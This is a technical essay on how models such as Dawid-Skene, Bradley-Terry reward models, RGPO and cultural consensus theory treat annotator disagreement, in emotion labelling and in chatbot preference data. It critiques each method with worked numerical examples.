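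Suppose an annotator is 90% accurate in the first half of a yes-or-no task and 60% accurate in the second half. Each answer should multiply the odds of the label they chose by 9 in the first half and by 1.5 in the second. The model estimates an overall accuracy of 75% and multiplies the odds by 3 throughout, so it gives the early answers too little weight and the late ones too much.

Previous items can also affect an answer. Öhman and colleagues cite earlier findings of this and suggest that choosing one emotion may bring a related one to mind for the next label. They couldn't test this because nobody had varied the order in which annotators entered their labels. Inconsistency alone doesn't measure drift either, because it can also come from carelessness or a change of mind.

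A richer model can let error rates change over time to account for learning and fatigue. Mood is harder to model when annotators report their own feelings, because it can change the correct answer rather than the annotator's accuracy. Someone who finds a song sad on Monday and soothing on Friday may be right both times.

### When most people choose "neutral"

Dawid-Skene needs annotators to be mostly right, and they may not be for subtle emotions. Kim and Wallraven (2021), in *Label quality in AffectNet*, asked 13 people to relabel 800 photographs of faces deliberately chosen to be confusing, 100 for each of the original dataset's eight labels. Of the 10,400 new votes, 83% differed from the original label, compared with the 87.5% expected from random guessing.

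Either the 13 people did little better than chance or the original labels for these faces were nearly worthless, depending on which set is taken as correct. Each original label was one annotator's judgment, so neither set records what the people in the photographs felt. Dawid-Skene would treat the new majority label as correct and could assign it a high probability.

The new votes shifted heavily toward "neutral" and "happy". Many faces do look neutral, but annotators also use the label when they are unsure. *DAiSEE* reports seeing this in early trials and leaves "neutral" off its scale so that annotators have to commit to an answer. A separate "unsure" answer helps, as long as the model doesn't count it as a vote against every emotion.

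### Scores turned into categories

Valence and arousal are continuous, so their scores must be divided into categories before Dawid-Skene can be applied. This can separate two nearly identical scores and group very different ones together. Keeping all nine points of a common rating scale avoids drawing new boundaries, but it requires 72 free parameters for each annotator.

Becker, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DimStance*, provide figures that show how serious the boundary problem can be. Five native speakers in each of five languages rated the attitudes that texts expressed toward particular targets, such as nuclear energy or a politician. The table gives the typical distance (root mean squared error) between one annotator's score and the group's average on a scale from 1 to 9:

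| Language | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.70 | 2.20 |
| German | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| Chinese | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 2.13 | 2.88 |
| Swahili | 2.96 | 2.89 |

Becker and colleagues count an average valence between 4.5 and 5.5 as neutral. If an English text averages exactly 5 and individual scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.7, only about 23% of annotators would give a score in the neutral range. The other 77% would divide evenly between positive and negative. A model given only these categories would represent the annotators as two opposed groups, even though most of them gave scores near the middle.

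Arousal had the larger error in three of the five languages. The errors for Chinese are low partly because the ratings span a narrow range. Positive Chinese texts averaged 6.1 for valence and negative ones 3.9, compared with 7.1 and 2.8 in English, so annotators had less room to disagree. The Swahili valence error doesn't fit the published averages, which are so extreme that five ratings between 1 and 9 couldn't lie more than about 2.8 points from their own mean on this measure. The final Swahili scores may therefore not be simple averages of the same ratings.

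### DAiSEE and EmoS

Two emotion datasets built with Dawid-Skene show several of these problems together. For the older one, *DAiSEE* (2016), 112 students watched an educational video and a recreational one in front of a webcam. Crowd workers then rated ten-second clips of the students for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration. Each state had its own four-level scale from "very low" to "very high", so a student could be both bored and confused. The separate scales avoid treating emotions as mutually exclusive, but Dawid-Skene still treated the four levels as unrelated categories.

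A total of 1,690 workers took part, and ten rated each of 12,583 clips. Psychologists agreed on labels for 1,157 of the clips, and the team removed every worker whose weighted kappa with those labels was below 0.5. They then discarded clips with fewer than four remaining ratings, which left 9,068. The final labels matched the psychologists' on 70% of the clips that had both. This is a weak test, because the team had already used the psychologists' labels to decide which workers to keep. The psychologists, like the workers, were observers, so the match doesn't show what the students felt.

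In a second check, ten people saw 100 labeled clips and said whether they agreed with the labels. The majority accepted 84 of the labels, but showing people a label may encourage them to accept it. Disagreements over the other 16 were mostly about intensity, such as whether it was "low" or "very low".

Some levels were too rare for the model to learn how individual workers rated clips at those levels. Only 61 clips were labeled "very low" engagement. Even with ten ratings per clip, that is only 610 ratings from a crowd that began with 1,690 people. The imbalance also makes the dataset's results easy to misread. A classifier separated "engaged" from "not engaged" clips with 94.6% accuracy, but labeling every clip "engaged" would have been almost as accurate, because 94.3% of the clips had one of the two "engaged" levels.

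In *EmoS*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) used Dawid-Skene to build a test of emotion recognition for AI models. The test contains 4,403 clips in Chinese and 5,000 in English. The English clips come from MELD, an existing dataset based on the sitcom *Friends*. Three annotators labelled each clip. For the Chinese clips, they chose one of seven labels: anger, joy, sadness, fear, disgust, surprise or neutral.

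A confusion matrix for seven labels has 42 free parameters, so a model of three annotators has 132, including six for the label prevalences. One trio labelled 2,499 of the Chinese clips and another trio labelled the remaining 1,904. Only 3.3% of the Chinese clips received the label "surprise", or roughly 80 in the first batch and 60 in the second. The model therefore estimates each annotator's six free parameters for surprise from very few clips.

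The dataset puts a clip in its top quality tier if all three annotators agreed or if the model's highest posterior was at least 0.9. That tier has 3,372 of the Chinese clips (76.6%), but the annotators were unanimous on only 2,001. At least 1,371 disputed clips, or 57% of all disputed clips, therefore count as high quality.

A 2–1 vote can easily produce such a posterior when there are seven labels. Suppose that all labels are equally common, every annotator is 80% accurate, and errors spread evenly over the six wrong labels. Two votes for anger and one for disgust then give anger a probability of 0.95. With only two labels, the same vote and accuracy would give 0.80. The probability is higher with seven labels because two people are less likely to make the same mistake by chance. But emotion errors don't spread evenly. If people regularly confuse anger with disgust, a shared mistake is much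 more likely, and the model can allow for this only if it has estimated that part of the confusion matrix well.

The two batches also show how much the tiers depend on the model's estimates of the annotators' reliability. The first trio was unanimous on 44% of its clips and the second on 47%, but the top tier contains 43% of the disputed clips in the first batch and 77% of those in the second. The difference presumably comes from the estimated confusion matrices and the pattern of 2–1 splits.

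The same annotators could choose several labels from 28 finer emotions. In the first batch, they averaged between 1.4 and 1.8 labels per clip, and all three chose exactly the same set for only 7.6% of clips. Guo and colleagues describe some annotators as expansive, some as sparing and some as inclined to fall back on "neutral", and say that none of these styles is more correct than the others. Dawid-Skene can't treat these styles as equally correct, because it measures them all against one set of inferred labels.

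For the English clips, Guo and colleagues report changing 1,031 of MELD's original labels, or 24.2%. That percentage implies a total of about 4,260 clips, but the subset has 5,000, and 1,031 is 20.6% of that. Based on the description of the data files, these changes appear to come from converting the annotators' votes on finer emotions into the seven basic labels, not directly from Dawid-Skene. More than half of the new labels had a confidence below 0.7. The team checked the changes by hand and found that only a small fraction fixed plain errors, such as duplicate clips with different labels. Many of the other changes may have replaced one reasonable reading with another.

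These choices affect how AI models score. The main results use 800 high-confidence clips, and a model gets no credit for an answer that only one of the three annotators gave. Some answers marked wrong on disputed clips may be ones that a careful person also gave.

### When annotators can share a standard

Several of these failures have technical fixes. A model can allow several emotions per item, represent faint emotions and personal thresholds, keep scores continuous, and let annotators change over time. But all of these fixes estimate how each person's answers differ from a common target, so they don't help if there isn't one.

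For conveyed emotion, however, researchers can create a correct answer by writing a manual that defines high arousal, training people to apply it and testing whether they do. A rater who then ignores the manual has made a mistake, as has a radiologist who misapplies a diagnostic rule.

Hallmen, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fusion with Pre-trained Models for Psychotherapy Outcome Prediction from Emotional Dynamics*, use ratings of this kind for 106 recorded therapy sessions. Four psychology graduates completed 30 hours of training and contributed ratings only after the group reached a set level of reliability. When a patient's words and manner conflicted, they were to go by the face, voice and other visible signs. A licensed psychotherapist supervised them monthly. Their final reliability was 0.74 for valence and 0.73 for arousal on Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent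 the group's average is.

Training may also help with less formal tasks. Barthet and colleagues compared ten researchers from their university with the ten best of 25 online workers and found the researchers more reliable at rating engagement. But they measured each person against the median of that person's own group. The researchers also used the same room and equipment, so some of their extra agreement may reflect a common setting or outlook rather than greater accuracy. Barthet and colleagues say that affect has no ground truth apart from what annotators supply.

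Recent and older figures together suggest that arousal isn't always harder to rate than valence:

| Ratings | Measure | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusing faces, Kim and Wallraven | Correlation between two raters | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Video calls, raw scores, Valstar and colleagues | Correlation between two raters | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Video calls, normalised scores, Valstar and colleagues | Correlation between two raters | 0.49 | 0.50 |
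| Therapy sessions, Hallmen and colleagues | Cronbach's alpha for the group | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Raters agreed much less on arousal than on valence when they judged still photographs, but about equally on both when they could watch and listen to people over time. On the video calls, normalising the scores removed the small difference between arousal and valence, so differences in how individual raters use the scale may explain part of arousal's poor reputation.

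Cronbach's alpha has to be read with care because it rises with the number of raters. If *n* raters have an average correlation of *r* with one another and use similar ranges, then

alpha = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For arousal on the video calls, six raters with an average correlation of 0.40 give a reliability of 6 × 0.40 / (1 + 5 × 0.40) = 0.80, which Valstar and colleagues report and describe as very strong. By the same formula, if all four therapy raters scored every session, two of them would correlate at only about 0.4.

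A correlation of 0.4 is still good evidence of a common signal, since the average correlation would be 0 if scores reflected only unrelated private feelings. Under a simple model in which each score is a shared part plus a personal part, 40% of the variation in one person's scores is shared and 60% is personal. Averaging many raters' scores estimates the shared part well. The personal part need not be error, though a single-truth model assumes it is, and the shared part can include a bias common to all the raters.

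Even a reliable rating may not capture what the patient went through. Hallmen and colleagues tested whether the trained raters' scores helped to predict questionnaires about patients' symptoms, well-being and feelings during the session. Adding the scores to the information AI models had extracted from the patients' faces, voices and words did not significantly improve the predictions. The study had only 106 sessions, so it could have missed a small benefit. The AI models may also have picked up the same signals as the raters.

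## What happens when preference labels are treated as noisy reports of one true preference?

Developers train most chatbots partly on preference labels. The standard methods give each answer one quality score, the same for everyone, and treat it as noise when an annotator chooses the lower-scoring answer. An annotator who consistently prefers short answers when most people prefer long ones can then look inattentive.

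### How choices train a chatbot

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual three-stage procedure. First, the developer trains a language model on good answers written by people. A second model, called the reward model, then learns from the preference labels to give each answer a score *r*. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour.

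Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If the two scores are equal, an annotator is equally likely to choose either answer. If A scores one point higher, the chance of choosing A is 73%, and at two points it is 88%. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to all of them does not change the probabilities.

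*Judging with Confidence* (2025) points out that fitting this formula implicitly treats different people's choices as noisy estimates of one underlying preference. The formula can still record how people are divided. If 60% of people prefer A, the best-fitting gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and more votes only make that estimate more precise. With Dawid-Skene, more votes would instead push the estimated probability that A is better toward 1.

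The division usually disappears at other points in the procedure. Developers commonly reduce each pair's votes to a majority label before training, which makes a 3–2 vote look the same as a 5–0 vote. Adjusting the chatbot then magnifies whatever gap remains. If the penalty has strength τ, the best chatbot gives each answer with a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × exp(*r*/τ)

Suppose the chatbot was equally likely to give A or B at the start, and 60% of people prefer A. At τ = 1, it will give A 60% of the time. At τ = 0.1, the odds of A over B are 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58 to 1, so the 40% of people who prefer B will rarely get it.

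Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Rearranging the formula above gives an answer's score in terms of how much more likely the chatbot has become to produce it. The developer can put that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the chatbot on the choices directly, by minimising

loss = −log σ(τ[log(π(A)/π<sub>0</sub>(A)) − log(π(B)/π<sub>0</sub>(B))])

Here A is the chosen answer, π and π<sub>0</sub> are the chatbot's current and starting probabilities of giving an answer, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)). DPO is simpler, but it still assumes one score per answer.

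Training a reward model on every annotator's vote doesn't necessarily preserve their disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained some Bradley-Terry reward models on majority labels and others on all the individual votes. They then tested whether a small gap between the scores of two responses predicted strong disagreement among annotators about that pair. The AUC was between 0.44 and 0.49 for both kinds of training, slightly worse than guessing.

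### One reliability number per annotator

A common extension gives each annotator *j* a reliability parameter β<sub>j</sub>:

P(annotator *j* prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β<sub>j</sub>(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

An annotator with β<sub>j</sub> = 0 chooses either answer with equal probability, and one with a high β<sub>j</sub> nearly always chooses the higher-scoring answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) restricts β<sub>j</sub> to values between 0 and 1 and interprets it as the annotator's commitment to the task. This rules out opposite tastes, because every annotator is at least as likely to choose the higher-scoring answer as the other one. A negative β<sub>j</sub> would allow disagreement, but it would reverse every preference, so someone who liked shorter answers than the majority would also have to like less accurate ones.

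Suppose half of the pairs differ only in accuracy and half only in length. Most people prefer the more accurate or longer answer, which always scores two points higher. Ben likes accurate, short answers, and he follows his own taste as consistently as anyone else. He chooses the higher-scoring answer on 88% of the accuracy pairs and 12% of the length pairs, or 50% overall. His best-fitting β is therefore 0, the same as a coin-flipper's. With this value, none of his choices would affect the reward model, including the ones about accuracy.

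In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that preference data usually have no "true label", because annotators may legitimately differ. In their model, an annotator treats each pair either carefully or carelessly. A careless annotator chooses at random, and a careful one chooses a given response with a probability equal to the share of the population that prefers it. This describes a randomly chosen person's answer to one pair reasonably well, but it describes Ben badly because he takes the same minority side on every length pair.

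Giving each annotator their own scores would allow for Ben's taste, but only if the data record who made each choice. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that even with only two annotators, no method can always recover their average scores from pooled choices if their scores differ. For example, 60% of the pooled choices would favour A if both annotators chose A 60% of the time, which gives an average score gap of 0.41. The pooled data would be the same if one chose A 99.9% of the time and the other 20.1%, but the average gap would be 2.76.

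### Dawid-Skene for preferences

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid-Skene directly to preference labels. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), assumes that each pair of answers has one of three latent labels: A is better, B is better, or they are tied. Each annotator has a three-by-three confusion matrix, and EM estimates the matrices and the labels together. RGPO gives each pair its most probable label and discards the ties, because DPO needs a winner and a loser.

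An annotator's reliability score is the average of the three diagonal entries in their confusion matrix. RGPO uses these scores to weight the votes on each remaining pair, leaving out votes for a tie, and calculates the entropy *H* of the weighted split, from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even one. The pair's influence on training is then

weight = ½(tanh(1 − *H*) + 1)

With four equally reliable annotators, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88, a 3–1 split 0.59 and a 2–2 split 0.50. An evenly split pair that isn't labeled a tie therefore counts more than half as much as a unanimous one.

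Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs of answers and 227 annotators. Each pair has four labels, two from ordinary crowdworkers and two from screened experts. For HelpSteer2, Huang and colleagues used a version with 11,824 pairs that keeps the individual annotations. Annotators scored each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale, and the difference between the scores of the two answers in a pair serves as the preference.

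They trained two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. They then measured how often an automated judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions, after a correction for the judge's bias toward long answers:

| Data and method | Llama, without RGPO | Llama, with RGPO | Qwen, without RGPO | Qwen, with RGPO |
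|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6% | 38.3% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5% | 63.3% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0% | 42.9% | 54.6% | 55.8% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8% | 31.8% | 44.3% | 46.4% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6% | 40.3% | 31.0% | 38.5% |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7% | 38.8% | 47.6% | 48.2% |

Huang and colleagues also report uncorrected AlpacaEval win rates and results on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult queries. Across all three measures, RGPO raised 32 of 36 results, and 15 of the gains were statistically significant. The four losses, all for Qwen, were at most 1.1 percentage points.

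RGPO's largest gains came with SimPO, which did badly on HelpSteer2 without it. The released Llama model had an uncorrected win rate of 31.6% before Huang and colleagues trained it further. This fell to 12.3% after SimPO alone and to 25.6% after SimPO with RGPO. RGPO therefore prevented much of the drop, but five of the six models trained on HelpSteer2 with RGPO, including this one, had lower uncorrected win rates than before the extra training.

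### What an inferred tie contains

Simple vote aggregation labelled 12.3% of MultiPref pairs and 11.7% of HelpSteer2 pairs as ties, while RGPO labelled 29.0% and 31.9% as ties. Huang and colleagues interpret the increase to mean that RGPO identifies ambiguous pairs on which annotators disagree and removes noise by discarding them.

"Tie" may be a misleading name for the third latent label. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that a tie can mean that annotators have no preference between two answers. But Dawid-Skene's latent labels only group items that annotators labeled in similar patterns. The "tie" group could just as well contain pairs on which half the annotators strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B.

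Suppose that on clear pairs, annotators choose the better answer 80% of the time, the worse answer 10% of the time and a tie 10% of the time. On contested pairs, they choose A 40% of the time, B 40% of the time and a tie 20% of the time. Two votes for A and two for B, in a given order, have a probability of 0.0064 if A is clearly better, 0.0064 if B is, and 0.0256 if the pair is contested. If the three groups are equally common, the posterior probability that the pair is contested, which is labelled "tie" in the model, is two-thirds, even though no annotator voted for a tie.

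Not every divided pair ends up in the latent tie group. In one published example, four annotators split 2–2 over advice on keeping food warm, and RGPO labeled A as better. In another, two annotators preferred each version of a story and a fifth called it a tie, and RGPO selected B. The group represents indifference if annotators mostly answer "tie" on its pairs, and disagreement if they mostly choose A or B. The confusion matrix row for latent ties would help to settle which it is, but Huang and colleagues don't report it.

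The reliability scores also depend on the answer the model infers. An annotator who never answers "tie" scores zero on ties, so their overall score can't exceed 0.67 even if they always identify the better answer on the other pairs. Someone who ignores the answers scores 0.33. The average score on MultiPref was 0.646, with most annotators between 0.5 and 0.8. Some of the apparent unreliability may therefore come from people who had a definite preference on pairs the model labeled as ties. Huang and colleagues attribute the few scores below 0.4 to annotators with very few labels.

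It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from estimating reliability and how much from dropping contested pairs. When Huang and colleagues kept the weights but removed the Dawid-Skene step, Llama did no better than with plain DPO on two of three measures. Most of the benefit therefore came from relabelling and discarding pairs. They also tried removing labels whose annotators had reported low confidence, which helped less. But this removed only 4% of individual labels, whereas RGPO left 19% fewer pairs for training than simple aggregation did. A fairer comparison would drop the same number of pairs as RGPO, choosing those with the most evenly split votes, without estimating anyone's reliability.

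Huang and colleagues also report that RGPO speeds up training, which they attribute to cleaner data and better weighting. Each pass through the MultiPref data took 19% less time, as one would expect with 19% fewer pairs.

### Column positions as annotators

HelpSteer2 poses a more basic problem because its data don't identify the annotators. Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list instead, attributing every pair's first label to "annotator 0", its second to "annotator 1", and so on. This produced six annotators with reliability scores between 0.479 and 0.699.

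*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 1,000 people annotated the data and that the same people rarely labelled the same items. Each position must therefore combine labels from many people. The confusion matrix for "annotator 0" does not describe any one person, and two labels from the same person can receive different weights if they appear in different positions.

The positions also differ in which items they cover. Three people rated each item, and Wang and colleagues recruited two more only if the first three disagreed strongly about its helpfulness. If the list keeps that order, the later positions exist mainly for contested items. A low reliability score there could reflect the items rather than the people. (The sixth position is unexplained, since Wang and colleagues describe using at most five annotators per item.)

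Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these substitutes can add error to the reliability estimates. They defend them by pointing out that the positions differ in reliability scores and rating patterns, with higher and less variable scores in the first three, and that RGPO improved results on HelpSteer2. But the recruitment rule would produce such differences even if all annotators were equally reliable, and discarding contested pairs could improve the results without any information about annotators. One could test this by shuffling each pair's labels among its positions and running RGPO again. If the gains remained, they couldn't have come from differences between annotators.

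### Whether higher win rates serve dissenters

RGPO's results also don't show whether its models satisfy the outvoted annotators. Both benchmarks use a language model as the judge, so a win rate measures how often that judge picks the model's answers. Suppose 60% of users like detailed answers and 40% like brief ones. If the judge favors detail, a chatbot that always gives detailed answers could win most comparisons and still disappoint the 40% every time. AlpacaEval's length correction reduces this bias but leaves others, such as a preference for a certain tone.

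Automated judges often pick a winner where people disagree. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge the instructions used in Arena-Hard, and it picked a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed and 73.1% of those where they agreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%. When annotators disagreed about whether a chatbot should have complied with a request or refused it, the judge favoured the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

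A judge may also match some people's preferences better than others'. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that three language models agreed with MultiPref's crowdworkers more often than with its experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Huang and colleagues did not test RGPO directly, which would involve identifying the people it most often outvoted and asking them to compare answers from models trained with and without it.

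They anticipate the objection that preferences have no single truth. They describe the latent preference as a statistical estimator that combines conflicting annotations into one signal, and write that it is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer". This is a fair defence of the inferred label, because a developer who needs one training label per pair has to summarise the votes somehow, and majority vote doesn't establish an objective answer either.

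The defence works less well for the reliability scores. If the latent label only summarises people's preferences, an annotator who departs from it is unusual but not necessarily unreliable. Giving that person's votes less weight requires a further reason to think they were careless or mistaken. Huang and colleagues supply one by assuming that the latent preference reflects a "ground-truth quality difference" between the answers, but their defence was meant to avoid that claim.

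### Choices without a stable preference

It can also be a mistake to accept every vote as a sincere preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that researchers should ask whether preference labels express preferences at all before asking how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, then gave unrelated answers when asked again months later.

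A preference label might record one of several things. Some labels are non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no preference but must answer anyway. Others record preferences that people construct on the spot, based on whichever consideration comes to mind, and these people might choose differently on another day. Some labels are artifacts of the task, for example because the annotator misread the question. The remaining labels express genuine preferences, which tend to be stable over time and across different wordings.

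In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' answers, one annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical prompt and answer differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions describe only cases selected for being inconsistent, so they don't show that most preference labels are meaningless. The researchers also based the classification partly on content. They treated greetings as something nobody could have a stable preference about, so inconsistent scores for greetings were bound to count as non-attitudes.

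Ghafouri and colleagues found similar instability in PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were. When the same person rated two prompts with equivalent meanings, the scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, usually because the remaining annotators saw more harm. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data toward leniency. But part of the link between inconsistency and leniency may come from the measure itself, since someone who gives every prompt the maximum score never counts as inconsistent. Removing inconsistent annotators may therefore favour strict ones, whether or not they judge more carefully.

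In a small experiment for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between pairs of answers, then repeated their judgements three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, and were less consistent when they had originally called an answer only "slightly better". If each person had a usual choice for every pair and made it 80% of the time, they would agree with themselves at this rate, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with the same usual choices would then also agree only 68% of the time.

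This makes disagreement between annotators harder to interpret. Jha reports that the two experts who judged each MultiPref pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. If people disagree with themselves on roughly a third of pairs, much of that disagreement could come from unstable choices rather than different tastes. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that even qualified evaluators struggle to be consistent when both answers are complex and good.

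A reliability parameter can represent some of this instability, because non-attitudes produce nearly random answers. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a developer can't tell what to do from a single scale running from noisy to reliable. The developer has reason to discard a label that reflects a non-attitude, but to rewrite the task if the question was badly worded. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive, both may answer consistently, so repeating the questions wouldn't reveal the problem.

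### Why preference annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement directly. Annotators clearly disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Three of the researchers read 50 of these pairs from each dataset and recorded what seemed to explain the disagreement. A pair could have several causes, of which these were the main ones common to both datasets:

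| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

In MultiPref, another 20% involved two answers that refused the request in different ways. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual inclinations influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. However, they inferred the causes from the answers and didn't ask the annotators. When two answers differ in length, annotators may have disagreed about length, but a careless click would have produced the same disagreement. The researchers agreed moderately with each other about the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

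In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), however, 49.4% of annotators' written explanations contained words associated with correctness and 31.2% contained words associated with length. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a language model classified only 5.9% of explanations as mentioning style, but annotators had instructions to focus on substance. These figures cover all preferences, including unanimous ones, so correctness can be the most common reason for preferring an answer even if length is the most common reason for disagreeing.

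In HelpSteer2's ratings, correctness had a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness, while verbosity had a correlation of only 0.06. Wang and colleagues take the low figure as a sign that length had little influence on annotators. It could also arise if some people preferred longer answers and others shorter ones, since opposite tastes cancel out in an average.

Filtering may have hidden some of those differences. Wang and colleagues kept only the three annotators who agreed most on each item, removed people who consistently disagreed with others, and dropped items on which the scores were still far apart. They excluded about half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, partly because the guidelines were clearer and partly because filtering had removed much of the disagreement. They acknowledge that some differences between annotators come from personal preference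 rather than misunderstanding.

Expertise might also divide annotators. Jha examined the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs, but this could happen even if experts and crowdworkers had the same preferences. If all four annotators come from a single population in which 82% prefer the same answer, then when each group agrees internally, the groups will choose opposite winners about 9% of the time by chance. Showing that expertise made a difference would require the same comparison between experts and other experts.

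### Facts and tastes in the same choice

A single correct answer is most plausible for questions of fact, such as the date of a treaty or whether a program runs. For these questions, a reliability model can reasonably treat labels as noisy reports of that answer and give more weight to annotators who know the subject.

An overall preference is a poor measure of correctness. Huang and colleagues present a HelpSteer2 pair about probability as an example of reliable consensus on an objective question. All six annotators preferred answer A, which wrongly places the point (0.5, 0.75) at the centre of a square with sides of length 1, and (0.1, 0.9) in its top right corner. They may still have had good reasons to prefer A, such as its worked example, but their agreement doesn't show that its facts are correct. A model trained to imitate the answer could learn its mistakes along with its explanation.

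Questions of length, tone and format usually have no single correct answer unless the guidelines create one, for example by limiting responses to 100 words. The same is true of many questions of value, such as how much a chatbot should criticise a user's request.

How to treat preference labels therefore depends on why the developer is asking for them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) discusses a 2022 project in which Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't select them for agreeing with one another. It interprets this as treating annotators' judgements as evidence, which makes it relevant how well they think about hard questions. If the developer instead wants to know what people like, each annotator is the authority on their own preference, and expertise doesn't give anyone's preference more weight.

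If annotators rate correctness and length separately, as in HelpSteer2, a developer can apply a reliability model to the correctness ratings and keep the range of opinion on length. Even if annotators agree on the separate ratings, some disagreement about the overall choice will remain. Suppose one answer is clear and brief but contains a small error, and the other is accurate but tedious. Annotators who agree on this can still choose differently because they disagree about how much the error matters.

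## Which models allow more than one right answer?

Some models replace an item's single latent label with group truths, one for each group of annotators, which may differ from each other. In the invented crowd of ten, two people sincerely disagreed with the other eight about 30% of the clips. A model with two group truths can represent that crowd without counting anyone's answers as errors, but each person's group must be either given or inferred from the labels. Anthropologists faced this problem early, because the people they interview may not all share one set of beliefs.

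### Cultural consensus theory

An anthropologist who asks townspeople which diseases are contagious may want to know what the community believes, rather than what is medically correct, and has no answer key for those beliefs. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to estimate both the key and each person's knowledge of it from the answers alone. Their method, cultural consensus theory, uses much the same idea as Dawid-Skene. It assumes that one answer key applies to everyone, that people answer independently, and that a given person is equally likely to know the answer to every question.

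In the model, person *i* knows an answer with probability D<sub>i</sub>, called their cultural competence, and otherwise guesses evenly among the *L* options. Two people give the same answer if both know it, if one knows it and the other guesses it, or if both make the same guess. Adding these cases gives

P(*i* and *j* match) = D<sub>i</sub>D<sub>j</sub> + (1 − D<sub>i</sub>D<sub>j</sub>) / *L*

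If M<sub>ij</sub> is the share of questions on which they match, rearranging gives

D<sub>i</sub>D<sub>j</sub> = (*L*M<sub>ij</sub> − 1) / (*L* − 1)

With two options, the right-hand side is twice the agreement rate minus 1, the same quantity that gave Ann's accuracy. Her competence is 0.8, because someone who knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest is right 90% of the time.

Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. The competences estimated from agreement had a correlation of 0.93 with those calculated from the real answers. Weighting the students by competence gave the right answer to every question except one, which it got wrong because most students mistakenly believed that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton.

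*Competence, Agreement, and Luck* questions whether competence scores reflect real differences between people, even when there is one answer key. If every student taking a 40-question test had the average competence of 0.49, lucky and unlucky guesses alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 0.14. The actual standard deviation was 0.19, so chance could account for roughly half of the variance.

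### Testing for one answer key

Cultural consensus theory includes a test of its assumption that everyone draws on the same answer key. If they do, the corrected agreement rate between any two people equals the product of their competences. Factor analysis finds the competences whose products best fit the table of agreement rates, then looks for further patterns in the remainder. Each pattern, or factor, has an eigenvalue that measures how much of the table it accounts for. The data pass if the first eigenvalue is several times the second and everyone's score on the first factor is positive. *Cultural Mixture Modeling* (Mueller and Veinott, 2008) gives the usual rule of thumb as a ratio above 3.

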